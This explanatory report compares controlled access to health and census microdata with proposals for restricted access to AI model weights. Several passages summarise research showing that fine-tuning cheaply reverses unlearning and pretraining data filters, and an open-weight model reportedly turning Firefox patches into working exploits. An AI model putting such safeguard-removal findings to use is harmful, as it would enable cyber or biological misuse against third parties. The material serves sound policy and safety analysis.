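# Controlled access to genomic and statistical data as a template for restricted AI model weights

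## The data access regimes and the problem posed by model weights

A trained AI model consists of numbers called weights, billions of them in a large language model. A training program adjusts the weights little by little until the model's outputs look right. A computer can then turn any input into an output by multiplying and adding with the weights. The weights are stored in an ordinary file, and anyone who has the file and the hardware to load it can run the model without its developer. They can also alter the model by training it a little more on their own examples, which is called fine-tuning.

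Developers mostly handle model weights in one of two ways. Some publish them for anyone to download without an identity check, which is open access. Others keep them on their own servers and let customers send in text and receive text back. The second arrangement limits what outside researchers can study. To find where in the network a model represents a particular fact, they have to read the weights and the intermediate values they produce. To test whether a dangerous skill returns after a few hours of fine-tuning, they have to change the weights, and they would rather not have the developer decide which changes to allow. Publishing the weights gives researchers this access, but it gives the same access to people who want the dangerous skill. It is also irreversible, because taking down the download link doesn't remove the copies on other people's machines.

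A developer in that position may want an intermediate level of access, where people it has vetted can work on the weights under conditions it sets. Custodians of medical and statistical records have run such arrangements for decades. Under controlled access, a named user gets specified material for an approved project under a signed agreement. The material is usually microdata, meaning records on individual people or firms rather than tables and totals. Custodians face a problem similar to the developer's, because the detail that makes a record useful also makes it risky to share. Agencies have tried releasing less revealing versions, such as anonymised samples and synthetic records. In *How Does Data Access Shape Science?*, Nagaraj and Tranchero (2023) judge that none of these is nearly as valuable for research as the full records.

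### Four regimes

dbGaP, the database of Genotypes and Phenotypes, dates from 2006 and belongs to the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), the country's main public funder of medical research. NIH's National Library of Medicine administers it. The repository holds people's genetic data together with facts about their health; recent additions to dbGaP include a study of bone cancer in children and another of infants infected with SARS-CoV-2 and RSV. The supply comes largely from NIH's own grantees. NIH expects them to deposit large-scale human genomic data in a repository it has designated, and their institution certifies that the data are fit to share. Each dataset falls to a data access committee, the body that decides whether a request fits the permitted uses. According to NIH's *How to Request and Access Datasets from dbGaP*, a committee can approve a request, reject it or return it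 for revision. The right to apply goes with rank: dbGaP takes no project requests from graduate students or postdoctoral fellows.

UK Biobank is a British charity that recruited 500,000 volunteers between 2006 and 2010. They answered questions about their health and lifestyle, gave physical measurements and biological samples, and agreed to let the charity follow their health records. Researchers in universities and companies in any country have been able to apply for access to the data since 2012. According to UK Biobank's *Oversight Committee Report* (2026), tens of thousands of researchers on several thousand projects received downloads over the next twelve years. The data was de-identified, which means it came without names or other direct identifiers but may still be traceable to a person. Around 2020 the charity added a secure research platform, where researchers work with the data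 without taking it away, and in 2024 it made the platform the default. It suspended the platform in April 2026, after sellers had listed participants' data on a Chinese marketplace.

The US federal statistical research data centers are the oldest of these regimes. In 1982 the Census Bureau set up a unit to combine its microdata and give outside researchers restricted access, at first only at its headquarters near Washington. The first remote center opened in Boston in 1994. There were 31 centers by 2019, and *Federal Statistical Research Data Centers* (Census Bureau, 2026) puts the current number at 37. Their data at first covered manufacturing and now include censuses and surveys of households and businesses, linked employer-employee records, and files from other federal and state agencies. Universities and Federal Reserve Banks host the centers. Each host provides the room and reimburses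 the Bureau for the on-site administrator, according to *Expanding Equitable Access to Restricted-Use Data through Federal Statistical Research Data Centers* (America's DataHub, 2023). The room contains no Census data. According to *The Researcher Handbook* (FSRDC, 2026), the Bureau swears researchers in and holds them to the same secrecy as its own staff, and they work on its servers from terminals without hard drives. Researchers on some qualifying projects can now connect from elsewhere.

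This user base is small compared with UK Biobank's. The Census Bureau's *Boston* profile counts a little over 150 active local investigators at the oldest remote site. NCSES's *2025 SAP Annual Report* records 317 applications in 2025 through the portal for confidential data across the federal statistical system, and not all of those were for the centers. The users also come from a narrow set of places. Castro (2024), in a talk with the same title as the DataHub paper, counted 125 member organisations, 62% of them universities in the top research class. Distance seems to explain part of this. Nagaraj and Tranchero compared empirical economists whose institution gained a center with similar economists elsewhere. A center on campus raised use of the data by 116 to 118% of the sample average, although anyone could in principle have travelled to another city. The same economists published about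 18% more papers in top journals. Some of that gain went to people who never used the data but picked up topics and methods from colleagues who had. Controlled access can therefore benefit researchers well beyond its direct users, although Nagaraj and Tranchero concede that the absolute number of papers stays low.

The UK has several research data facilities rather than a single national one. In early 2003 the board of the Office for National Statistics (ONS) received a proposal for a virtual research data centre where academics could analyse sensitive microdata under controlled conditions. Similar platforms now exist at the tax authority, the Northern Irish statistics agency, the Scottish Safe Havens, the SAIL Databank in Wales, the National Health Service and the UK Data Archive, holding data that ranges from business surveys to health and administrative records. *The Present and Future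 of the Five Safes Framework* (Green and Ritchie, 2023) reports that all of them describe their governance in the same five terms. The Digital Economy Act 2017 wrote most of those terms into law, with separate accreditation for projects, people, settings and outputs under the UK Statistics Authority.

### The Five Safes

That vocabulary came with the 2003 proposal. Its drafters had worked it out in 2002, when a statute from 1947 still governed the ONS's business data and recognised no purpose for collecting them except to produce aggregate tables. Their version had four parts: projects, people, settings and outputs. By 2008 the ONS had added safe data, so that the scheme could also describe files it published openly, where the only protection lies in the file itself. People first called it the "ONS security model"; the present name came from New Zealand in the early 2010s. The five questions,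 roughly as *The Five Safes* puts them, are:

- Safe projects: is this use of the data appropriate, lawful, ethical and sensible?
- Safe people: can the provider trust the users to behave appropriately?
- Safe settings: does the place of access limit unauthorised use and mistakes?
- Safe data: does the material itself carry a risk of disclosure?
- Safe outputs: could the results give away something confidential?

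The framework's proponents see its five elements as more like adjustable controls than tests that a system must pass one by one, although the word "safe" has caused trouble by suggesting the latter. A statistical office that posts a file on the internet has no control over projects, people, settings or outputs, so it has to anonymise the data fully. A secure platform with vetted users and inspected outputs can leave the data almost untouched. A designer may think about each control separately, assuming that colleagues can set the others as needed, but has to judge the combination as a whole. *Using the Five Safes* groups projects, people and settings as managerial controls, and data and outputs as statistical ones, but a system has to be judged on the mixture of the two.

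Green and Ritchie give the reason in a small piece of notation. Suppose people and setting were the only two dimensions. A simple trade-off model would read

safe use = f(people, setting)

as though a provider could buy less of one with more of the other. In practice each depends on the other, so the expression should be

safe use = f(people | setting, setting | people)

where the bar means "given". How likely a user is to blunder depends on the computer system, and how well the system's controls work depends on what the user has learned. Nobody knows the values to put in. Green and Ritchie therefore defend the framework's refusal to produce a score, and they mention the chance that an authorised user sells sensitive information as an example of something no model can estimate.

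Safe data is the hardest dimension to adjust for model weights. Ritchie has suggested treating it as the residual, which means settling who needs the material, for what purpose and where, and then reducing the detail to fit. He allows that sometimes the detail is fixed in advance and the other dimensions have to adjust. A weights file seems to be such a case. A data provider can remove postcodes from a health dataset and leave most studies intact, but a weights file has no equivalent column that a developer could remove. The developer can offer a smaller model, or one from which it has tried to train out a hazardous skill, but the researcher would then not be studying the model that matters. More of the protection therefore has to come from controls on people, settings and outputs.

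Brennan and colleagues called the Five Safes framework a box-ticking exercise in 2019, and Culnane and colleagues objected in 2020 that nobody can define an absolute standard of safety. Green and Ritchie answer the second objection convincingly, since the dimensions are scales, not absolute standards. Their answer to the first is weaker. They agree that people tick boxes, mention a government body that declares itself "Five Safes compliant", and blame the implementation. But UK Biobank also had an entry for every dimension. It counted the security terms of its contract as the safe setting and its review of researchers' publications as the check on outputs, though neither would stop a user who wanted to take the records. Because the framework accepts a signed promise as a "setting", it depends heavily on the honesty of whoever applies it.

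Other writers want more dimensions. The Australian Computer Society proposed five, including safe organisations, safe lifecycle and safe response, which covers what a provider does after an accident. Green and Ritchie reply that extra categories overlap with the existing ones and invite turf wars, and that any competent plan for people and computers already includes a breach policy. They may be right about statistics, but the case for a separate response heading is stronger for weights, because the developer cannot recall a file once it has escaped and must decide beforehand what it would do instead.

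### Which question comes first

Ritchie and Tava argue in *'Five Safes' or 'One Plus Four Safes'?* that safe projects stands apart from the other four. They had long asked trainees to rank the five, and had heard good arguments for putting each one first. Statisticians traditionally start with safe data, because harmless data cannot hurt anyone, while Ritchie had favoured starting with the users. Then the Australian government consulted the public on a data-sharing law, and most of the worries were about purpose. People wanted to know who decides what is in the public interest, and what stops data approved for one use from being used for another. On Ritchie and Tava's account, safe projects determines whether the data should be shared at all, and people, settings and outputs are the means of carrying out that decision. If nobody can show that the likely benefit outweighs the cost and risk,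 there is no reason to consider them. Boniface and colleagues go further and treat an ethical basis for access as non-negotiable.

Green and Ritchie hold that no element inherently comes first, although Ritchie, writing with Tava, puts purpose first. The two positions differ less than they seem to, because a provider designing a new system has to begin with purpose, while one with a platform already running has a fixed setting and fits projects to it. Approving a purpose does more to restrict access to data than to model weights. A committee that approves a study of diabetes can release only the variables the study needs, so the approved purpose shapes what the researcher receives. With weights, a project to study how a model represents chemistry needs the same file as a project to make the model better at chemistry. Reviewing the purpose still screens out bad requests, but it doesn't limit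 what someone can do with the file once they have it.

The UK's statistics regulator, the Office for Statistics Regulation (OSR), recommended in July 2023 that the UK Statistics Authority review the framework, given twenty years of new technology and more complex linking of datasets. Ed Humpherson, the OSR's Director General for Regulation, has since floated loosening the project requirement by replacing "safe projects" with "safe programmes". He gives the example of a researcher looking for links between wealth and health who cannot know in advance which variables will matter. Under project approval, she has to apply again if she names the wrong ones, whereas programme approval would cover the whole area. Ritchie told him that the present rules also push researchers to ask for as much data as possible at the start, because amendments cause delays. Others warned that what one group calls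 a programme another calls a project, and suggested that data owners publish the uses they will never approve.

Humpherson calls the idea a starter for debate. It has some appeal for weights, since people probing an unfamiliar model are often in the same position as his wealth-and-health researcher. But it would also mean relying even less on the only control that considers the purpose of the work.

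### From data to weights

The Australian Computer Society raised the problem of AI systems, which prompted a debate over whether they belong under people, settings or outputs in the Five Safes framework. A 2022 review by Jefferson and colleagues concluded that the existing five categories can handle AI models. UK Biobank's oversight committee worries that a model trained on participants' records could reproduce them when prompted. In these discussions AI is a user or a product of restricted data, whereas proposals for tiered access to AI models would restrict the weights themselves.

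Anyone who wants to lend out model weights the way data custodians share data would face these tasks in roughly this order. They first have to specify the harm they fear, because a leaked model may harm people who have no connection with it, whereas a leaked health record harms the person it describes. Next they decide how many levels of access to offer and whether a light identity check is enough for some of them. For the rest, they need a way to judge applications and an agreement backed by audits and penalties; the record of breaches is the best guide to how well such agreements hold. Then they choose between sending the file to users and keeping it on a platform, where they would have to inspect what users take away. At some point they have to end access and confirm that copies have been deleted. Somebody also has to fund all of this before it can become a working scheme for a particular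 set of weights.

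## Defining the harm: loss of privacy and misuse of a capability

Data custodians mainly guard against loss of privacy, whereas a developer lending out model weights would mainly guard against misuse of a capability, where someone uses the model to do damage that would have been impossible or much harder without it. The distinction matters because a control makes sense only against a particular harm. Removing names from a health dataset makes it harder for a neighbour to look up somebody's diagnosis, but removing them from a model's training data would do nothing to stop a criminal who wants the model to write malicious software. Likewise, restrictions that lapse after two years might be reasonable for a model that newer ones have overtaken, but indefensible for people's DNA.

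### How re-identification works

Re-identification means working out whom a de-identified record describes. An attacker usually does this by searching for records that fit a few known facts about a person, a method called matching. If only one record fits, the attacker learns everything else in it.

Rough arithmetic shows why a few facts can be enough to single out one person's record. AP's *Health data of 500,000 members of a UK project offered for sale* (2026) lists gender and month and year of birth among the details that the UK Biobank data on sale in April could include. The volunteers were 40 to 69 when they joined between 2006 and 2010, which allows about 400 months of birth, or 800 combinations with gender. Spread evenly, half a million people would come to about 600 per combination. If one person in ten thousand has a certain operation in a certain month, anyone who also knows about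 the operation and its date will nearly always find a single record.

The Guardian tried to find a volunteer's record in UK Biobank data in March 2026, after finding that researchers had accidentally posted participants' data online. The volunteer gave the newspaper some facts about her health. Rocher and Morley note in *UK health data research infrastructure must take privacy risk seriously* that two easily known facts were enough to find her. They also cite earlier work by Rocher showing that records with ordinary demographic and health details are often unique, even in an incomplete dataset.

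UK Biobank's chief executive, Rory Collins, replied in a letter to participants that the charity had "no evidence of any of you being unwillingly identified" in 14 years of sharing data. He argued that the woman had supplied the matching details herself, so the test did not show a failure of confidentiality. But he conceded that nobody can completely remove the possibility of identification.

The lack of known cases is weak evidence, because someone who finds a colleague's record has no reason to tell the charity. The woman's cooperation doesn't help Collins much either. It made the experiment ethical, but a former spouse or an employer may know the same sort of facts without asking her. But one success with one volunteer can't show how often matching would work, and neither side cites a participant a stranger has harmed this way. Rocher and Morley explain that the UK Information Commissioner's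 Office doesn't wait for such a case, and treats records as personal data if someone could re-identify them with public resources and standard investigative techniques. When the sale listings appeared a month later, technology minister Ian Murray told lawmakers he couldn't fully guarantee that nobody could be identified.

### What one copy of a model can do

For misuse, the clearest recent case involves software. Firefox's developers publish a security fix in their source code before the update containing it reaches users, and a skilled reader can use the fix to find the flaw. *Open-weight models*, a running list of findings from Epoch AI, a group that measures AI progress, includes an October 2026 test in which GLM 5.3 did this for six Firefox releases and produced working attacks that needed one click from the victim, at roughly $1,000 each. GLM 5.3 is an open-weight model, meaning anyone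 can download its weights, so one person with a modest budget could attempt the same thing.

Other results are less alarming. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) ran the model's predecessor, GLM-5.2, through a simulated 32-step attack on a corporate network, which it thinks would take a human expert about 20 hours. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* reports that GLM-5.2 kept pace with a leading closed model, Claude Opus 4.6, as far as step 11 and then stalled. The simulated networks had no active defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms, so a real company should be harder to attack. However, AISI cautions that it didn't tune the open models for best performance, so the results may understate what they can do. CAISI, AISI's US government counterpart, judged GLM-5.2 probably the most cyber-capable open-weight model at its release, but still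 significantly less capable than the strongest closed American models.

The biological evidence is more limited. Evo 2 is a model trained on genomes, but its developers left out viruses that infect eukaryotes, the group of organisms that includes humans. In *Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern*, Bloomfield, Berke and colleagues (2026) report that some of them fine-tuned the model on human-infecting viruses. It got better at predicting viral sequences it had not seen and at predicting which variants of SARS-CoV-2 escape immunity. The second improvement is worrying, but these tests of prediction don't show that a user could make a dangerous virus.

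Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026), in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, found something closer to no uplift. They trained versions of ESM-2, a model of protein sequences, with and without viral proteins and compared how well each predicted the effect of mutations. For the family that includes influenza, the viral data made almost no difference. Most of the benefit was in retroviruses, the only family for which they could be confident of an effect. They add that no benchmark yet translates such scores into biological risk. Yassif, writing for the Nuclear Threat Initiative, forecasts that biological models "could soon" make it possible to design pathogens more dangerous than natural ones. A developer can therefore justify restricting a cyber model by pointing to working attacks, but the case for restricting a biological model rests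 largely on what it might do in the future.

### The two harms compared

| | Leaked health records | Leaked model weights |
|---|---|---|
| Who is hurt | The people described, sometimes their relatives | Third parties with no connection to the file |
| How many | Often one at a time, at most everyone in the file and their families | Perhaps nobody, perhaps a great many at once |
| How much has to leak | One record can be enough | Usually the whole file |
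| Can a careless but honest holder cause it? | Yes, by exposing the records | Only if the file then reaches someone who will misuse it |
| Can anyone undo it? | No | Not the leak, though potential victims can sometimes protect themselves |
| How long the material stays sensitive | For life, and longer for relatives | Until openly available models match it |

The amount of data that has to leak to cause harm affects what a provider should watch for. On a secure research platform, a provider of health data has to worry about a single person's details appearing in a table of results. The weights of a large model can take up hundreds of gigabytes, and a thief who steals only a tenth of them probably can't run the model. A cap on outgoing traffic is therefore a much better control for weights than for records.

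Carelessness and malice call for different measures. UK Biobank responded to the accidental uploads with compulsory training, a tool that checks researchers' code before they publish it, and daily automated searches of code websites. These are reasonable ways to help people who want to follow the rules, and a developer would need them too, because a careless upload would make the weights available to anyone. But they don't stop a holder who intends the harm, and with weights, one such holder may be enough to cause it.

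Neither kind of leak is reversible. Murray said that the sellers' listings had come down and that nobody had bought the data, which is about the best outcome available, but even that depends on there being no other copies. A participant can't replace a leaked genome, whereas the potential victims of a leaked cyber model can at least install updates if somebody warns them in time. A breach plan for weights therefore has to cover warning outsiders as well as trying to recover the weights.

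The two cases also differ on consent. UK Biobank's volunteers agreed to certain uses of their data, so a use outside those terms wrongs them even if nobody identifies them. Inoue (2026), in *Ethics of Health Data Infrastructures*, sees this as the core problem with the April listings, because participants' data had moved without authorisation from approved research governance into a commercial setting. A data access committee can judge a request against the terms participants agreed to, although Rocher and Morley cite criticism that UK Biobank's documents left participants uninformed about the risks.

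It also gives participants some power, because they can leave. England abandoned a planned central database of family doctors' records in 2016 after 1.5 million people opted out, and a similar backlash delayed its successor in 2021. A custodian that loses trust can lose its supply of data. Nobody has this power over model weights. People whose writing went into the training data may have complaints, but about the training rather than about who gets access to the weights. The people whom a hazardous model might hurt never gave any consent that they could withdraw. Any pressure on the developer to be careful has to come from elsewhere, such as the law or its own staff.

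### How long the material stays sensitive

A genome reveals information about its owner's inherited risks for as long as the owner lives, and about their children and grandchildren after that. UK Biobank's youngest volunteers are now in their fifties, so its custodians should plan for the data to remain sensitive into the next century. Better matching methods may also make an old leak more harmful.

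Restricted weights lose their special value once anyone can download an equally good model. Epoch AI estimates that since January 2026 the best open-weight models have trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months, or 8 points on its index of general capability. That is about the gap between OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. The estimate, from May, is Epoch's latest for general capability. Its October estimate for cyber skills alone is 6 to 7 months. AISI found a gap of 4 to 7 months in its own tests, down from 6 to 10 months through most of 2025.

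These figures may be too low. *How far behind are open models*, a post on the forum LessWrong, compares public benchmarks with private ones and suggests that the public ones understate the gap by almost a factor of two. If that held for Epoch's index, four months would become nearly eight. The post also notes that outside companies that host open models may run them in a degraded form, which would make the gap look larger than it is.

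An average also hides sudden jumps. AISI saw some of the largest gains in its testing in April 2026, from the closed models Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, and it declines to predict whether open models will match them on the same schedule. The decay also happens only because other developers keep publishing their weights. If they all began restricting their best weights, each file would offer capabilities that are hard to get elsewhere for longer.

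Even so, a scheme for weights probably has to protect them for months or a few years, while a genomic repository has to protect its data for generations. The danger remains after open models catch up, because anyone can then carry out the same attacks, but the restriction will have given defenders some time to prepare. The short period also makes slow approval a bigger problem. A researcher who waits four months may get access to a model just as an equally capable one appears for free download.

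### Safe data for a weights file

For weights, safe data could mean leaving hazardous material out of the training data or trying to remove the knowledge afterwards. Developers mostly attempt this removal through further training, to make a model refuse dangerous requests or seem to forget a subject. Both approaches are vulnerable to additional training by whoever holds the weights.

Removing dangerous knowledge from a model after training is a weaker protection than leaving it out of the training data. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) note in *Deep Ignorance* that fine-tuning can consistently undo existing removal methods within several hundred steps, a step being one small round of adjustments to the weights. They instead trained language models of 6.9 billion weights from scratch on filtered data. Their stricter filter dropped every document that contained at least two terms from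 a list related to biological threats. This cut over 8% of the documents and did no damage they could detect to unrelated abilities. The filtered models withstood up to 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on the missing subject.

The safeguard outperforms the alternatives by an impressive margin, but Maiwald and colleagues calculate that reversing it would cost less than $100 in computing if the attacker already has suitable text. O'Brien and colleagues also found that a filtered model could use dangerous information placed in its prompt. None of the defences they tried survived an attack that combined fine-tuning with looking up information.

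Maiwald and colleagues found something similar for proteins. Leaving viral proteins out of the training data hurt performance on viruses, especially in larger models, but barely affected performance on other proteins. Fine-tuning on the missing families then restored almost all of the lost performance. This cost $47 to $79 in rented processor time for a model with 3 billion weights, the most expensive case. The cost rose with model size, so it might become a barrier for much larger models, but nobody has shown that yet. Fine-tuning a filtered model on laboratory measurements of non-viral proteins alone also closed 63% of the original gap in predicting viral mutations. An honest holder of the model could therefore undo part of the protection by accident, without ever using the withheld data.

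The low prices apply only if the missing data is easy to find. Protein data mostly is, and Yassif thinks that attempts to withdraw what is already public would probably fail. Bloomfield and colleagues therefore propose tiered access controls on new pathogen data. Leaving data out of a model works best when outsiders can't get that data, so safe data for weights may depend on controlled access to the omitted data.

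Maiwald and colleagues mention one technique that comes closer to deleting a column from a spreadsheet. During training, the developer steers knowledge of a hazardous subject into a small subset of the weights, which can be removed before release. This would produce two versions of the model, one for wide release and one for trusted users, though the full version would still need protection from those users. Researchers have tried the technique on language models of up to 5 billion weights, which is small by current standards.

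### The same leak rate, two different risks

A small calculation shows how much the choice of harm matters. None of the numbers comes from data. The assumptions are:

- 100 institutions each hold a full copy, and each has a 1% chance of leaking it in a given year.
- The research is worth £20 million a year, whether it uses health records or weights.
- Each leak of the health records leads to the re-identification of 20 people, at a cost of £10,000 each.
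- Each leak of the weights has a 1% chance of enabling an attack that open models could not have enabled, and the attack costs £10 billion.
- Leaks are independent, and each one counts separately.

The expected loss per year is

holders × chance of a leak × expected harm per leak

For the health records, the expected loss is 100 × 0.01 × (20 × £10,000) = £200,000, a hundredth of the value of the research. Each of the half a million participants has a 1 in 25,000 chance of being re-identified each year. Many people would accept that risk, though the 20 who are re-identified might not. For the weights, the expected loss is 100 × 0.01 × (0.01 × £10 billion) = £100 million, five times the value of the research. If the weights stay special for only six months, the loss falls to £50 million and the scheme still isn't worth running. To break even over a full year, the developer would need to cut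 the leak rate to 0.2% per holder or lend to 20 institutions instead of 100.

The two schemes would also look different to the people running them. Both custodians should expect about one leak a year, but the developer would see no attack in roughly 99 years out of 100, so its record would look clean even in the year before an attack.

The result depends heavily on the assumed 1% chance that a leak enables an attack. If the true chance were 1 in 100,000, the expected loss from the weights would fall to £100,000 a year, and the health records would be the bigger problem. The Firefox attacks make a figure that low hard to defend for a strong cyber model, but it may well be right for a protein model like ESM-2.

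## Setting release levels in official statistics

A statistical agency can issue the same survey in several versions with different amounts of detail, so it seldom has to choose between publishing the survey and withholding it. The Census Bureau does this with the American Community Survey, a yearly survey of US households that covers subjects such as income, education and commuting. Most users only need its tables. An economist who wants to know how rent affects commuting needs individual records, but slightly altered ones may be enough unless she wants to study a particular town.

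| Version | What the agency removes or alters | Who may have it | What research it no longer supports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published tables | Individual records, and figures for small places or groups | Anyone | Questions that combine variables in ways the agency didn't tabulate |
| Public-use microdata | Names, exact places, extreme values, fine categories | Anyone | Studies of small places, rare groups and very high incomes |
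| Synthetic microdata | All real values, or all the sensitive ones | Anyone, or people who file a short application | Finding relationships that the agency's model left out |
| Licensed file | Names and some detail, but less than in a public-use file | Researchers who accept a licence | Work that needs exact places or rare details |
| Full microdata on a secure research platform | Names and other direct identifiers | Vetted researchers with an approved project | Little, apart from results too revealing to take away |

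Researchers download a licensed file to their own machines, and the licence limits what they may use it for and where they may keep it. *Using the Five Safes* explains that agencies still blur such files because researchers can be careless or forgetful, so the agency has to assume things will go wrong.

The Census Bureau (2026) sets a minimum population even for tables. It publishes one-year figures from the survey only for places with at least 65,000 people, or 20,000 for a supplementary set. Figures for smaller places combine five years of answers.

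### Making a public-use file

If a respondent were a 61-year-old surgeon earning $1,340,000 a year in a county of 9,000 people, her neighbours could recognise her record without her name. The table below shows how an agency might disguise it, using invented cut-offs.

| | Confidential record | Public-use record | Method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Place | County of 9,000 people | Area B, 140,000 people | Coarser geography (the county becomes part of Area A), then a swap with a similar household in Area B |
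| Age | 61 | 63 | Random noise |
| Occupation | Orthopaedic surgeon | Doctor | Broader category |
| Income | $1,340,000 | $780,000 | Top-coding |
| Commute | 43 minutes | 45 minutes | Rounding |

Top-coding replaces every value above a ceiling with one fixed value. If that value is the average of everyone above the ceiling, total income stays correct, but all of those people now have the same income in the file. The noise has also raised the surgeon's recorded age to at least 62, when people can start claiming a Social Security pension, so a study of early retirement would wrongly count her as eligible. The swap protects her neighbours as well, because nobody can be sure that any household's location in the file is its real one.

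The Bureau has used all of these methods. According to *Public-Use vs. Restricted-Use*, the smallest areas in the survey's public-use file have at least 100,000 residents, and the Bureau doesn't disclose how many records it swaps. Researchers therefore can't correct for the swapping, and some of their results may be biased.

In *Fully Synthetic Data for the American Community Survey*, Census Bureau statisticians Freiman, Totty and Dajani measured how the alterations to the public-use file affect research results. They assembled about 1,700 statistics that a researcher might estimate with a model. Almost 300 could not be produced from the file because of coarsening or top-coding. For the rest, they checked whether the file led to the same conclusion as the confidential data (a significant positive effect, a significant negative effect, or neither), and it did 94% of the time. If the missing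 statistics count as failures, a researcher would reach the right conclusion for roughly 77% of the whole list. That is good for a file anyone can download, though the Bureau chose the list and another selection might give a different figure.

### Synthetic data and validation servers

To make synthetic data, an agency fits a statistical model to the real records and draws artificial records from it. Freiman and colleagues first draw locations from those in the real data. They then add one variable at a time with a decision tree, which sorts people into groups by the variables already filled in. For example, the program would place an artificial 45-year-old nurse in a group of similar people and draw her income at random from that group. Some variables must be drawn together, because drawing everyone's age separately would make some children older than their parents.

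The prototype synthetic data agreed with the confidential data 90% of the time, compared with 94% for the public-use file. The researchers also simulated an intruder who had the unprotected records and matched them to files with names. They then built the synthetic data with and without the people this intruder had identified. The share of those people who had a lookalike in the synthetic file for their state differed by at most 1.1 percentage points between the two versions, so a lookalike is weak evidence that the real person is in the survey.

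The 90% figure doesn't address the main objection to synthetic data. *A Threat to the ACS from the Bureau Itself*, written when the Bureau first announced its plans, points out that modelled data capture a relationship only if somebody has deliberately put it in the model, so they are poorly suited to finding anything unexpected. Ruggles, a demographer who opposed the plan, cites research which found that the synthesis methods didn't preserve the relationship between people's insurance status and their position in the household. A researcher studying that relationship would have found nothing and couldn't have known that the data were at fault.

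A validation server deals with this by letting researchers try their analysis on the real records without seeing them. The Bureau's longest-running example uses the Survey of Income and Program Participation (SIPP), which it has linked to tax and benefit records. The Census Bureau's *Synthetic SIPP Data* describes the procedure:

1. The researcher applies with a short description of the project and a list of variables. Staff check only whether the file contains what the project needs, and usually approve within five business days.
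2. The researcher downloads the synthetic file and writes a program that runs on it without errors.
3. Bureau staff run the program on the confidential records.
4. They check the results for anything that could identify a person, and email what they approve.

The service is free, and the Bureau strongly urges researchers not to publish without using it. It can take as little as seven business days, but staff process uploads only twice a month and limit how much output they will check for each project. The Bureau has also offered a synthetic file of business records through a server at Cornell University.

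Stanley and Totty, in *Synthetic Data and Social Science Research*, compared analyses on the synthetic SIPP file with the same analyses on the original. They conclude that synthetic data could be sufficient for many purposes and that validation could resolve the remaining doubts about accuracy. But nobody has tried this at the scale of the American Community Survey. Ruggles counts about 170 users of the synthetic SIPP file in seven years, about 15 of whom had results validated. Staff can validate results for 15 users by hand, but a survey with thousands of users would need a largely automatic service.

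### Rebuilding records from published tables

Agencies long assumed that tables were safer than records, because a table only contains totals. But several tables about the same few people can pin down the records behind them. Suppose a block has three residents and the agency publishes three tables, each leaving out one variable:

- Sex and race: a white woman, a white man and an Asian man.
- Race and age: white people in their 20s and 60s, and an Asian person in their 40s.
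- Sex and age: a woman in her 20s, and men in their 40s and 60s.

The Asian man must be in his 40s, so the white man is in his 60s and the woman is in her 20s. Anyone with the tables can therefore work out all three complete records. Garfinkel, Abowd and Martindale (2018) describe the general method of converting the tables into equations and solving them by computer.

The Census Bureau tested whether individual records could be reconstructed from the tables it published for the 2010 census. It had protected the census by swapping some households, and then published more than 150 billion statistics, many of them for single blocks. Its rules for releasing individual records were much stricter, allowing only a 10% sample and no area with fewer than 100,000 people. Abowd, Adams and colleagues (2023), in *A Simulated Reconstruction and Reidentification Attack on the 2010 U.S. Census*, used 34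 of the 180 sets of tables to solve for each resident's sex, age group, race and ethnicity. In 70% of blocks they could prove, from published figures alone, that they had recovered every record correctly. Those blocks were home to 97 million people, just under a third of the population.

The recovered records had no names and included the swaps, so the team matched them with other files that did have names. Within the fully recovered blocks, the team looked at 3.4 million people whose race and ethnicity differed from the most common combination on their block. An attacker could infer with 95% accuracy what these people had told the census.

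Critics replied that much of the apparent success was luck. Ruggles and Van Riper make this case about an earlier version of the experiment in *The Role of Chance in the Census Bureau Database Reconstruction Experiment*. Roughly, 80 possible ages and two sexes give 160 combinations, so in a block of 50 people an invented woman of 34 would match a real one about 27% of the time. Francis, in *A Note on the Misinterpretation of the US Census Re-identification Attack*, inferred people's race and ethnicity from a version of the 2010 census data to which the Bureau had applied its newer protections. He argues that the Bureau can't have meant to prevent that inference, so it shouldn't count the same inference from the original tables as a breach.

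Luck is a good explanation for matches on age and sex in large blocks. It is a poor explanation for the 3.4 million, because guessing the most common answer on each block would get all of them wrong. It also can't explain blocks where only one set of records fits the tables. Francis makes a fair point that learning someone's likely race from their neighbourhood is different from recovering their answer. But Abowd and colleagues seem to have recovered the answers of people who differ from their neighbours. The harm is still limited, since the variables were basic and these people make up about 1% of the population. The Bureau's team was also not a neutral judge, because it was defending its new system against the same critics.

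MTPR's *A Trump push to cut 'statistical noise' could mean less data* (2026) reports officials' explanation that the 2010 census tables, though unchanged since their release, had become riskier because computers had improved and voter lists and commercial databases had become easier to get. The Bureau could protect the next census better, but it couldn't take back the 2010 tables.

### The 2026 ban on noise

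For the detailed tables of the 2020 census, the Bureau adopted a system based on differential privacy, which adds random noise to the published figures, calibrated so that no single person's answers make much difference to the result. Abowd and colleagues report that this system defeated their attack while keeping the figures accurate enough to draw voting districts, and that neither suppression nor heavier swapping did both.

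On 4 June 2026 the Department of Commerce, the Bureau's parent department, banned the use of noise in any statistical product. Its *Disclosure Avoidance for Statistical Products* (2026) makes coarsening the preferred protection and allows suppression (leaving figures out) as a last resort. A department spokesperson told NPR that indiscriminate noise had undermined confidence in the figures, but gave no examples when asked.

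The complaint about confidence applies to the older methods more than to the newer framework that provoked the row. The Bureau kept its swapping rates secret. The Tax Policy Center's *Commerce's Data Privacy Directive Could Weaken Tax Policy Analysis* notes that the newer framework let it report more openly how much its protections affected the data. Coarsening is easier to explain to the public than noise, but it also loses information. *Explaining Department Administrative Order "Disclosure Avoidance for Statistical Products"* (2026), from APDU, which represents users of public data, reports that even critics of the 2020 methods are worried. In the invented record above, the Bureau could no longer move the surgeon's household or change her age, but would have to give her age as 60 to 64 and perhaps put her in a larger area.

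*How Will Methodology Restrictions Affect Demographic and Economic Data?* (Jarosz, Lee and Dick 2026) reports that the Bureau reads the order as banning swapping, random changes to values, and synthetic data as a final product. Under this reading, synthetic files for testing code and validating results are still allowed, so the SIPP arrangement can probably continue, and research papers from the federal data centers are exempt. The Bureau expects to publish less detail for small places. Jarosz and colleagues expect this to send more researchers to the data centers, although smaller institutions already worry about cost and delay there.

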